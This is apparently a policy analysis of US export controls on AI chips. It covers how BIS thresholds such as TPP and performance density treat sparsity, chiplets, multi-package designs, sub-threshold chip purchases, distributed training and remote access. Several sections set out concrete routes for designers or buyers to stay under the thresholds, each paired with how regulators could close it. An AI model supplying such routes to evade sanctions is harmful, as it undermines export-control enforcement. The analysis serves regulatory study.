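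The evidence for language models is much weaker. Xiao reports that eight S30s ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM with 32-fold weight sparsity and a latency of 16.2 milliseconds for a short context. That would leave about 5.5 billion weights. The presentation gives no accuracy for the pruned model. Removing half the weights of a much smaller model ruined its reasoning until it was retrained at length, so there is little reason to assume that BLOOM still worked well. Each Moffett chip has a memory bandwidth of only 84 GB/s, a fortieth of the H100's, so an S30 is a poor substitute for an H100 on dense models.

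A more ambitious designer could exploit the wording of the rule. BIS prescribes the dense value for chips that process "both sparse and dense matrices", but doesn't address chips that process only sparse ones. For those, BIS could apply its general instruction to use the highest rate the manufacturer claims, and count the skipped operations. The manufacturer would reply that TPP measures multiply-accumulates and that a skipped one never takes place. The designer could avoid this dispute by adding a dense mode. If that mode could use only an eighth of the chip's multipliers, the dense TPP would be an eighth of the rate the hardware performs in sparse mode. BIS could prevent this by counting every multiplier that can work at the same time, in whichever mode is faster.

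### Nvidia Rubin

Sparse and dense speeds are harder to distinguish on Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, because the chip creates the zeros itself. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) gave its 4-bit speed as 50 quadrillion operations per second and described a feature called "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression". Nvidia's current product page labels that figure as sparse. The dense 4-bit speed is 35 quadrillion operations per second.

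In a technical article, Nvidia describes how the compression can work in attention, the part of a model that weighs each token against the others. The chip calculates a dense matrix of scores, compresses it into 2:4 form, and skips the missing entries in later steps. The user doesn't have to prune the model. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claims that the method also works in other layers, that most models need no retraining, and that accuracy stays close to the dense level on the benchmarks Nvidia tested.

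Hardware support removes one obstacle that Qin found on earlier chips, where software took so long to compress attention scores that the sparse version ran at about half the speed of the dense one. In Qin's quality tests, keeping the two highest of every four scores often helped models retrieve facts from long texts but never improved their results on maths problems.

| Figure used | 4-bit operations per second, quadrillions | TPP |
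|---|---|---|
| Dense | 35 | 140,000 |
| Sparse | 50 | 200,000 |

An exporter would probably use the lower value. A regulator who preferred the higher one might argue that the user supplies ordinary dense matrices and the chip processes them at 50 quadrillion operations per second, which is also the highest rate Nvidia claims. But the chip reaches that speed by discarding numbers, so its answer only approximates the dense product. Nvidia's label supports the same reading.

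The choice does not affect Rubin, which is far above every threshold, but it would matter for a smaller chip of the same design. With a dense TPP just under 2,400, such a chip would perform almost 600 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second and about 857 trillion sparse ones, and BIS would not count the extra 43%. Its maker might also describe the faster mode as compression without mentioning sparsity. BIS could make the label irrelevant by defining the dense rate as a chip's speed when it multiplies matrices that contain no zeros and discards none of their entries.

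## Splitting a design into smaller dies, packages or boards

US thresholds apply to each integrated circuit, so a designer can also get under them by dividing the same computing capacity among several circuits. In practice, BIS counts each package as one circuit. Splitting a chip into several dies inside one package therefore doesn't lower its TPP, but splitting it among several packages can take all of them outside the controls.

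### Chiplets and the cost of division

Chip makers divide large designs for ordinary commercial reasons, so a design with several dies is not a sign of evasion. The parts, called chiplets, are small dies that share a package and each do part of the work. The Open Compute Project's *Business Analysis of Chiplet Based Systems and Technology* (2024) cites an estimate that the chiplet market was worth $48 billion in 2024 and will reach $204 billion by 2032.

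The main saving is in yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, a simple model gives:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the example used by the blog youngju.dev (2026), about 90% of 100-square-millimetre dies work, compared with about 67% at 400 square millimetres and 45% at 800.

At that defect rate, 44% of dies the size of the H100's (814 square millimetres) would work, so each good one would use about 1,840 square millimetres of silicon. If the dies were a tenth of that size, 92% would work, and ten good ones would use about 880 square millimetres. The real saving is smaller because Nvidia can sell an H100 with some faulty blocks switched off, and each small die needs its own circuits for memory and links. If those circuits added 15% to the area, the ten good dies would use about 1,030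 square millimetres.

Splitting a design takes extra energy and time, because data has to travel between the parts. Dies in one package can sit side by side on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring, or be stacked. Rubin, a packaging technologist, describes Nvidia and AMD products that use both methods. As a rule of thumb, moving one bit between dies in a package takes about half a picojoule, and moving it between packages on a board takes about five. Nvidia's B200 joins its two dies with a 10 TB/s link. A link that fast would draw about 40 watts inside a package and 400 across a board, so links between packages have to be slower.

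Slower links are often good enough. Suppose ten packages, each with a tenth of the H100's arithmetic, run a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, with every matrix multiplication split among them. They must combine their partial results twice in each layer. At peak speed, they would together process about 14,100 prompt tokens per second. If the model represents each token as 8,192 16-bit numbers, each package would have to send about 67 GB/s, around a seventh of what an H100 can send over NVLink.

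Delay is the bigger problem when the system answers a single user. Liu's figures for linked H20s imply about 33 microseconds per exchange. Each token needs 160 exchanges, so the ten packages would generate fewer than 200 tokens per second no matter how fast they compute.

The designer also has to pay for ten packages, ten sets of tests and a more complicated board. But ten small square dies have about 3.2 times the total edge length of one large square die with the same total area. Memory connections usually run along the edge, so the divided design has room for more memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't count.

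### What counts as one chip

BIS adds up TPP over all processing units "on the integrated circuit". Entry 3A090 doesn't state outright that several dies in one package form a single integrated circuit, but there is good evidence that they do:

- For examples of integrated circuits, BIS refers exporters to a note in another entry, 3A001.a. That note includes multichip integrated circuits, in which two or more dies share a substrate.
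- The export rules have a separate term, "monolithic integrated circuit", for a circuit on a single piece of material. The IT Law Wiki reproduces the definition.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) tells exporters to calculate density from the area of each qualifying logic chiplet "within the package". Dividing one die's TPP by the area of all the dies would make no sense.
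- In its January 2025 rule for chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) warned that a customer could have a modest die built into a packaged item that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds. That can happen only if the thresholds apply to the package.

A lawyer could still argue for counting each die separately, because the same guidance calls a chiplet "a tiny integrated circuit" and BIS wrote in October 2023 that 3A090 depends on "the performance of a single chip". The argument is weak against the rest of the evidence, but BIS could have ruled it out in a sentence. For memory density, BIS does specify which area to use for a single die, a package and a stack.

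Separate packages on one board are separate integrated circuits. BIS controls a board or computer if it contains integrated circuits, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits" in 3A090. It doesn't add their TPPs together, so this rule doesn't cover a board full of chips that are each below the limits. When a commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian machines that contain a single controlled chip, BIS refused because companies could then circumvent the controls by building chips into larger products.

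Adjusted peak performance, the older 64-bit metric, covers several chips together. But a board with the H100's full 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second would score about 20, below the control threshold of 29 that applied in 2022.

The technical difference between a package and a board is shrinking, though the legal line between them is fairly sharp. Rubin expects chip makers to put optical connections inside the package, next to the processor, which raises bandwidth and reduces power use by avoiding long electrical wires on the board. Packages linked this way would behave more like one chip, but BIS would still count them separately.

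### Ten packages below 1,600

Every paragraph of 3A090 that covers processors requires a TPP of at least 1,600. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so if its arithmetic were split equally among ten packages, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and be uncontrolled. If it were split among nine, each would still be controlled, with a TPP of 1,759 and a density far above 5.92.

If the ten dies matched the H100's efficiency, each would measure about 81 square millimetres and have a density of 19.4, more than three times the strictest limit. BIS designed the density test for small, dense chips, but it exempts the smallest ones, those with a TPP below 1,600.

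A designer who prefers fewer, larger packages needs much more silicon. The table shows the total silicon needed to supply a TPP of 15,832 without a licence.

| Design | TPP per package | Density must be below | Total logic area, mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten packages | 1,583 | No limit | 814 at the H100's density |
| Seven packages | 2,262 | 3.2 | More than 4,947 |
| Four packages | 3,958 | 1.6 | More than 9,895 |

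Under the density limits, the ten-package design therefore needs by far the least silicon. A maker might still choose larger chips, as Nvidia did with the H20, because reusing an existing design saves development work and customers need fewer chips and links for a given capability.

BIS could lower the 1,600 floor, but it would then control many less powerful chips too. It could also treat packages that a seller joins with fast links as one unit, much as the composite theoretical performance metric combined processors until 2006. A seller could respond by shipping the packages separately and leaving the buyer to connect them.

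### Adding area to lower density

Inside a single package, extra dies can help a designer pass the density test. The lithography machines that print most advanced chips can expose about 858 square millimetres at once, so a single die with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of at least about 2.8. Spreading the same TPP across two dies of 751 square millimetres each would lower the density to just under the limit of 1.6.

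With enough silicon, a package can reach a TPP of just under 4,800, twice the H20's, without being controlled. At 4,799, it needs 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, or four dies of 750 square millimetres each. If all of that silicon came from an advanced process, the design would use it inefficiently, since two H20s offer almost the same TPP with about 1,630 square millimetres.

But the extra silicon doesn't have to do any arithmetic. BIS counts the whole area of each logic die made with non-planar transistors, including any memory on it, and counts every level of stacked logic dies. It excludes high-bandwidth memory and dies with planar transistors, the flat kind used in older processes. A designer therefore can't pad a package with the cheapest silicon, but can still use a 16-nanometre process, which has non-planar transistors and costs much less than the processes used for leading AI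 chips.

A 200-square-millimetre die with a TPP of 2,399 has a density of 12, so BIS controls it. If the designer adds 550 square millimetres of 16-nanometre logic, the density falls to just under 3.2 and BIS no longer controls the package. The designer gets the H20's TPP without paying for a huge advanced die. A wafer holds about 70,700 square millimetres of silicon, so at $4,000 per wafer the added area costs about $31 before losses and packaging.

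BIS might object that a blank die is not a "logic die". A designer could avoid that objection by giving the added dies real work, such as controlling memory and links. AMD already builds chips this way for engineering reasons. Its MI325X has eight arithmetic dies of about 115 square millimetres each, stacked on four dies of about 370 square millimetres each that handle memory and communication. Counting all twelve dies gives a performance density of about 8.7, compared with 22.7 for the arithmetic dies alone. The MI325X is controlled anyway because of its TPP, but a smaller chip of the same design would benefit from the lower density.

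BIS could close this gap by counting only the area of dies that perform multiply-accumulates. An H20 would keep its current density because all its logic is on one die.

Excluding planar dies can also inflate performance density, because arithmetic on a planar die adds to TPP but the die's area isn't counted. Suppose a package has a TPP of 1,500 on a non-planar die of 700 square millimetres and a further 500 on a planar die of 800 square millimetres. Its density is 2,000 ÷ 700, or 2.9, although its arithmetic is spread over 1,500 square millimetres. If every die is planar, the counted area is zero and the density is undefined. BIS would still control such a chip at a TPP of 4,800 or more, but below that the density limits can't be applied.

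### Huawei's dies from TSMC

Splitting can also hide a chip's purpose from the foundry, the company that manufactures it for the designer. The foundry may see only a bare die and never learn what else the customer puts in the package.

Since 2020, US rules have barred the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. But in 2024, analysts found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC, which had made matching dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but Patel and colleagues write that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo.

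Huawei joined two such dies in one package to make the Ascend 910C. The 910C's TPP is about 12,500, or roughly 6,250 per die, so each die was above the 4,800 threshold on its own and splitting the design didn't bring it under any limit. Huawei got the dies because TSMC didn't know who the real customer was, which makes this a case of concealment rather than gaming a metric.

The case still exposed a weakness in how foundries checked orders. Since 2023, BIS had told them to treat an order as suspicious if the product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a foundry that sells bare dies can't easily tell whether the customer will add memory or a second die. BIS later acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that contracts could prevent foundries from analysing their customers' design files.

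### The presumption for foundries

In January 2025 BIS stopped relying on customers' descriptions. It added 16 entities to its list of restricted foreign parties, including Sophgo, and told foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip controlled under 3A090.a. "Advanced" here means made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption binds only the companies that make or package the chip. BIS gave them three ways to rebut it:

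- **The designer's word:** An approved or authorised designer attests to a TPP and density below the limits. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Until 13 April 2026, designers based in Taiwan or certain other countries also counted as authorised if they had no Chinese parent and agreed to report on their orders. Since then, that status has lasted only 180 days from the date a designer applies for approval.
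- **Packaging by the foundry:** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved company:** One of 24 approved companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS gave no figure for 2028 but probably meant the 35 billion limit to continue.

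A company can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 140 million, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as having 28 billion. This can considerably overstate the total because real designs leave space unused. In close cases, the company can estimate the actual number from the design file.

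BIS adds up the transistors on every advanced logic die in the package, so two dies of 20 billion each exceed the limit together. This also makes it harder to lower performance density by adding silicon. If a 16-nanometre process fits 30 million transistors per square millimetre, the 550 square millimetres added in the earlier example count as 16.5 billion transistors, which brings the package to 44.5 billion, well over the limit. A designer could reduce that count by leaving the added dies nearly empty and counting transistors from the design file. An approved designer such as Nvidia doesn't need the count at all, because it can attest to TPP and performance density directly.

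The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer. TSMC also could not have relied on the transistor count if it had sent bare dies to a packager BIS had not approved.

The 30-billion limit is much looser than the thresholds it supports. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 198 per billion. At that ratio, a die with just under 30 billion transistors could have a TPP of about 5,900, and one with 8.1 billion would reach 1,600 at a performance density far above 5.92. A chip with between 8 and 30 billion transistors could therefore meet the definition in 3A090.a and still pass the transistor test. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is true of most orders, but a designer could build one deliberately. Such a chip would still need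 a licence, because passing the test removes only the presumption, but the foundry would again depend on the customer's account of its performance.

BIS could hardly have set the limit much lower without catching ordinary products such as the XRING O1, a phone processor with 19 billion transistors that TSMC makes for the Chinese company Xiaomi.

BIS also made a drafting mistake in one paragraph of the rule. As written, the paragraph presumes that chips with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are controlled, whereas BIS's explanation refers to chips exceeding the limit. BIS corrected another part of the entry in February 2025 but did not change this paragraph.

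### The change in November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese designer could have used the rule to order the ten-package design. Each die would have had about 8 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,583, so it would have passed the transistor test with an accurate count and fallen below every threshold in 3A090. The designer would still have had to stay off BIS's lists of restricted parties and use an approved packager or the foundry's own packaging.

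BIS has now closed that route for many designers. It wrote that it was reducing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a licence, and Morrison Foerster adds that the location of a designer's ultimate parent company matters too. The Korean trade press article *미, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that transistor counts no longer help designers based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, or Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only approved or authorised designers in those places can still rebut the presumption.

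Companies with a parent in China were already ineligible for approval under the 2025 rule. Unless BIS has relaxed that restriction, their foundries now need a licence for any advanced logic chip, including a phone processor like Xiaomi's. A Singaporean designer without such a parent can still apply for approval.

The article describes the purpose as stopping Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into parts below the transistor limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. It doesn't identify any chip designed that way, and BIS's 2025 example of a die just below the older 50-billion-transistor warning level was hypothetical. There is good evidence that Chinese buyers used intermediaries to reach TSMC, but no public evidence that anyone sized a design to fit the 30-billion limit.

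The change burdens legitimate businesses. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor test, according to 이. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, and the Korean chip industry fears losing orders.

The amendment deals with splitting more effectively than the thresholds do because its restrictions depend on who designed the chip, so BIS no longer has to decide how small a part must be before it is harmless. An approved designer can still sell a package with a TPP of 1,599 in China without a licence under 3A090, and the amendment doesn't limit how many a customer may buy.

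## Buying many chips that each fall below the limit

Entry 3A090 limits the performance of each chip, but not the number a customer may own. In 2023, BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" to match the performance of controlled chips. The test makes this more expensive but doesn't cap their total performance.

BIS also set no cap on quantity under Notified Advanced Computing, the licence exception it created mainly for chips in the two lower bands. An exporter selling to China had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to review the sale with other agencies. One notification covered every shipment under a purchase order, and transfers within China needed no notification. BIS could object to a large order, but the rule did not require it to object above any set quantity.

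### The cost of replacing an H100 with H20s

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an H20 has 2,368, so a buyer needs about 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. The table compares the two options. Its price ratio comes from Gao and colleagues' figure for the H800, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and cost 2.85 times as much as an H20.

| | One H100 | 6.7 H20s | Ratio |
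|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Logic silicon, mm² | 814 | 5,440 | 6.7 |
| Rated power, watts | 700 | 2,670 | 3.8 |
| Price, in H20s | 2.85 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 26.7 | 8.0 |

The buyer pays 2.3 times as much for the same arithmetic and gets eight times the memory bandwidth, which helps with generating text but does little for training.

DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. Matching their combined TPP would take roughly 13,700 H20s, in 1,712 servers instead of 256. If rental prices followed purchase prices, an H20 would cost about $0.70 an hour against $2 for an H800, and the run would cost $13.1 million instead of $5.6 million. If the larger cluster were also 20% less efficient, the cost would rise to about $16 million. A start-up would notice the extra cost, but a state or a large internet company could easily afford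 it.

### Why efficiency falls as chips are added

Engineers have three main ways to divide a training run among chips, and each loses efficiency for a different reason.

In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, the chips average their corrections to the model. Suppose 64 H100s train a model with 4 billion parameters on 4 million tokens per step. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, they finish each step's arithmetic in about 3.8 seconds. Each chip then sends about 16 GB, which takes 0.3 seconds over a 50 GB/s network connection.

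The same job would need 428 H20s. The timings stay the same if every H20 has its own 50 GB/s connection, but the buyer pays for 6.7 times as many connections and the switches to join them. If the 428 chips share the connection capacity that served 64 chips, the exchange takes 2.1 seconds, more than half as long as the arithmetic. Engineers can hide some of that time by overlapping the exchange with the arithmetic.

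Each H20 also gets only about 9,300 tokens per step, compared with 62,500 for each H100. A buyer who keeps adding chips must eventually either give each chip too few tokens to keep it busy or process more tokens per step. Beyond a certain point, the model learns less from extra tokens in a step than it would from the same tokens in a later step.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of a model to successive chips, like stations on an assembly line. The later chips wait for the first batch to reach them and the earlier ones wait for the last batch to finish. With p stages and m small batches per step, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

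idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

A pipeline with eight stages and 64 batches leaves its chips idle 7/71 of the time, or 10%. If a buyer replaces eight H100s with 54 H20s and gives each its own stage, the idle share rises to 53/117, or 45%. Running about seven copies of an eight-stage pipeline instead doesn't help much if the total amount of text per step stays the same, because each copy then receives only nine or ten batches and its chips are idle about 40% of the time. Smaller batches and better schedules, such as DeepSeek's DualPipe, recover part of the lost time.

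Tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided on its H800s, requires chips to combine their results in every layer. The H20 handles this well because it keeps the H100's full link speed. If eight H100s spend 7 milliseconds calculating and 3 exchanging data, communication takes 30% of the time. Eight H20s would spend 47 milliseconds on the same calculation and still 3 on the exchange, so communication would take only 6%. Chips with slow links lose much more of their time to communication.

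Larger clusters also break down more often. If one chip fails for every 50,000 chip-hours of use, a run on 2,048 chips stops about once a day and a run on 13,700 stops every 3.7 hours. If each restart takes 15 minutes, the smaller cluster loses 1% of its time and the larger one about 7%.

These losses depend heavily on the model, the network and the engineers' skill. A loss of a fifth or even a half would make it more expensive to substitute chips below the limit, but still possible, and a buyer with no legal access to H100s might accept that.

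### Chips not marketed for data centres

BIS exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. It said this would keep the new thresholds from covering more and more ordinary chips as technology improved. It also asked the public how to exempt other chips that would be of little concern for training large AI systems.

The density limits don't apply to these chips, so the exemption is more generous than the rules for data-centre chips. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,799 has twice the TPP of an H20, and 3.3 of them match the TPP of an H100. At the H100's density, the card's processor would need about 250 square millimetres of silicon, whereas a data-centre chip with the same TPP needs 3,000 to stay uncontrolled.

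The legal test depends on how the maker designs and markets the card, not on how the buyer uses it. A manufacturer that advertises a card to gamers can pass the test even if a third of the cards end up in server racks. The 2025 presumption for foundries changes little here, because an approved designer such as Nvidia can rebut it with its own attestation.

Gaming cards are weaker substitutes than their TPP suggests. Current ones have no NVLink, so they exchange data through the host computer. If that connection runs at 128 GB/s in total, as the H800's host connection does, the exchange that took eight H100s 3 milliseconds would take eight gaming cards about 21 milliseconds. The calculation would take 23 milliseconds, so the cards would spend almost half their time communicating. They suit work that needs little communication, such as serving many users with a model small enough to fit on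 one card.

Under the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception, BIS allowed exports of chips at or above a TPP of 4,800 if their makers did not design or market them for data centres. The exporter had to notify BIS before selling them to China and could not supply military users.

### How many chips Chinese companies have bought

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of the Chinese market for H20s. Nvidia expected $5.5 billion in charges when the US stopped sales in April 2025. At $10,000 per chip, that would cover 550,000 H20s with a combined TPP of 1.3 billion, equal to that of about 82,000 H100s or 40 clusters the size of the one that trained V3. The price is an assumption, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, but it excludes the H20s Nvidia had already delivered.

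The H200s licensed in 2026 are above the 3A090 thresholds, but they raise the same question of quantity. The licences for ByteDance and Tencent reportedly cover 100,000 chips each, which gives each licence a total TPP of 1.58 billion. The Federal Register text caps sales to China at half of a product's US sales, so the permitted quantity rises with American demand. If US customers bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to sell 500,000 to China.

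Companies can also use chips without buying them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. A company that can rent H100s in Malaysia doesn't need weaker chips, so a limit on each exported chip has little effect on it.

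### Training across many sites

A rule can limit the size of a cluster instead of the performance of a chip, but it may not work if operators can combine separate clusters effectively.

Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 GB/s. At 16 bits per parameter, each site must send 140 GB of corrections, which takes 112 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange corrections after every step, they spend 92% of their time waiting. If each site instead trains its own copy for 500 steps before the two average their changes, it computes for 5,000 seconds and waits for 112, or about 2% of the time.

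The two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of text than a model trained at one site. Adding sites makes the divergence harder to control. Each site must also have enough memory for a full copy of the model, unless the engineers divide the model between sites, which again requires frequent exchanges over slow connections.

Scher and Thiergart expect companies to use a few large sites as long as large training runs are legal. If a treaty banned such runs, a state that wanted to cheat would have a reason to spread one across many sites, even though that is less efficient.

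The 5,000-chip site in their warning about distributed training is large enough to be dangerous on its own if a limit exempts it. With H800s, it could repeat V3's final training run in 23 days. A treaty that exempted sites of that size would permit a model competitive with the leading ones of 2024, and a party could go further with distributed training. With a limit of 100 chips per site, the same run would take one site more than three years, so the party would have to coordinate dozens of sites.

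A low cluster threshold is useful even though it can't stop distributed training. It forces a violator to run more sites, with more staff and more traffic between them, all of which increase the risk of exposure. But it also requires inspectors to visit many more legitimate sites.

### Rules that count totals

For decades, US rules have added up the performance of multiple chips. Adjusted peak performance, the older 64-bit metric, covers a whole computer. In 2023, its control threshold was 29 and was due to rise to 70. A B300 scores 0.39, so a computer could contain 179 of them and stay under 70. Their combined TPP would be 9.7 million, equal to about 610 H100s.

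BIS has also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers since October 2022, and it extended that control to other arms-embargoed countries a year later. Such controls apply to machines as well as parts, but regulators must then define where one machine ends and the next begins.

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule set several thresholds in total TPP. One licence exception let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. The limit applied across all the customer's exporters, so a customer could not have exceeded it by buying from several sellers. BIS also excluded sales through distributors and required a certificate from the customer before shipment. JD Supra reports that for some transactions, the certificate had to reach BIS in advance if a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP.

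| Total | Limit, TPP | Equivalent in H100s | How a buyer could divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer in a calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | Set up more companies, or order in December and January |
| One shipment | 253,000,000 | 15,980 | Order several smaller shipments |
| One data centre or linked group (November 2026) | 12,000,000 | 758 | Use separate data centres |

A regulator can deal with new subsidiaries by counting a corporate family as one party. An authorisation for data-centre operators, reproduced by CustomsMobile and still in the regulations in August 2026, limited certain operators to installing 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of countries. It counted chips owned by the operator and by "all its subsidiary and parent entities", so moving chips to a subsidiary would not have escaped the limit. However, it counted only owned chips that met 3A090.a, which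 excluded rented chips and H20s.

### The remote-access threshold

BIS's November 2026 rule sets a licensing threshold for the total computing power that customers use over a network. An exporter needs a licence only if it knows that the data centre will provide an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million to customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and the law firms Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein all report the 12 million figure.

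BIS anticipated several ways around the rule. According to Morrison Foerster:

- The operator of a data centre needs a licence if it starts serving such customers above the threshold later on, even if it had no part in the original export.
- A foreign manufacturer cannot escape the rule by building a small proportion of US chips into its own equipment.
- Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning that operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

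Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

Even so, 12 million is a high threshold for one customer. A data centre with 757 H100s could complete V3's final training run in about five months. TPP is a rate, so the rule limits how much computing power a customer has at one time but not how long the customer can use it. A limit on chip-hours would cover both, though the operator would then have to record usage as well as capacity.

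A customer that needs more chips can divide the work among data centres. Renting 750 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators would give it 15,000, while each operator stayed under the threshold. If the chips are used to answer users' queries, the sites need no connection to each other, so they probably would not count as linked.

Training is a closer case. If the customer's own software exchanges parameters between sites every few hours, BIS could argue that the sites share work and replicate data. The operators could reply that they have not networked the sites and that occasional transfers over the internet don't turn 20 data centres into a unified whole. They may also not know what the customer is doing, and the licence requirement for exporters depends on knowledge.

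It is also unclear whether operators should count the computing power rented by each Chinese customer of a data centre separately or add it all together. BIS describes the control in one place as covering computing for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country and in another as covering computing for "companies". The threshold is reached at 758 H100s, so ten Chinese companies could each rent 750 in one building if operators count them separately, but not if operators add them together. Adding them together fits BIS's purpose better, because several customers could pool their capacity.

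The ownership test determines whose computing counts, including that of Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it doesn't require operators to add up what one group rents in different places. A company could also try to serve Chinese interests through a firm based elsewhere with no Chinese parent. BIS tells data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control, which makes this harder, but the outcome still depends on how well they check.

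BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it considers them less of a threat. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so a large internet company could rent capacity for recommendations and use part of it for training. The operator would have to monitor the workload to find out.

The largest gap comes from the per-chip thresholds. The rule covers chips in 3A090, computers that contain them and a few related categories. An H20 falls outside 3A090, so a data centre that contains only H20s doesn't need a licence under this rule, whatever its size. A data centre with 50,000 H20s could provide a Chinese customer with a TPP of 118 million, nearly ten times the threshold. BIS could close this gap by counting every chip above a much lower TPP, but that would bring many ordinary data centres into the system.

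BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change these details. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise. In the rule, BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export controls, so it doesn't have to rely on the wording of the threshold alone.

### Counting chips instead of sites

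A buyer can get around a limit on chips per shipment, customer or site by using more shipments, customers or sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a chip still counts if its owner moves it to another building. Operators of known sites would keep registers of what their chips had done. Inspectors would check those registers and work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. Dividing a cluster wouldn't reduce the total, but this approach requires trustworthy records of both the chips and their use.

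Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips with a secure processor that can prove how their owners have used them. They write that someone could train a forbidden model outside this system by secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the secure processor, or by stockpiling legal chips that don't need one. To prevent stockpiling, they propose that an international body keep a register of factories, relevant chips and data centres, and that intelligence agencies look for sites missing from it. Such a register would omit any chip that fell outside its definition of an AI chip.

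They accept that any technical threshold will be imperfect and want the parties to monitor and renegotiate it. They also think a treaty could probably exempt consumer graphics cards and that small amounts of unregistered computing would not stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

The arithmetic partly supports that view for very large models, but less so for moderate ones. About 2,500 gaming cards with a TPP of 4,799 would match the 12 million threshold, and a state could buy that many without attracting much attention. Matching 100,000 H100s would take 330,000 cards. At 450 watts each, they would draw about 150 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to hide at one site. Spreading the cards over a hundred sites would cut the load at each to 1.5 megawatts, but the state would then have to train a very large model on cards with little memory and slow connections.

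## Performance limits enforced by firmware

A limit on a chip's rating works only if the chip keeps that rating after the sale. Makers often sell a fast chip as a slower one by switching part of it off, and the method determines how easily someone could switch that part back on.

### Ways to lower a rating

A chipmaker can limit performance by leaving circuits out of the design, disabling them with fuses, or restricting them in software. Fuses are tiny links on the die that the chipmaker burns during testing to record which parts of the chip may run. Software limits can be in firmware, which configures the chip when it starts up, or in a driver, the program on the host computer that sends work to the chip.

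| Limit | Who could reverse it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits left out | Nobody | A new chip |
| Fuses | At most a specialist laboratory | High, and repeated for every chip |
| Firmware | The maker, or anyone who defeats its protection | High once, then very little per chip |
| Driver | The maker, or anyone who defeats its protection | Usually lower than for firmware, then very little per chip |

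Whether the cost of defeating a firmware limit recurs for each chip matters more than its size. Suppose a state spends $50 million once to defeat the limit on 500,000 chips, or $100 per chip. A laboratory method that costs $5,000 per chip would require $2.5 billion for the same stock.

The categories can overlap. If firmware reads a fuse to determine what to switch off, the limit is only as strong as the firmware.

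Chipmakers switch circuits off so that one design can serve many products and dies with faulty blocks can still be sold. If the maker can reverse the limits, it can also keep a single stock, decide late which version to ship, and charge for an upgrade afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the commercial example of Intel On Demand, which sells access to features already present in a processor.

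### What Nvidia has disclosed about its limits

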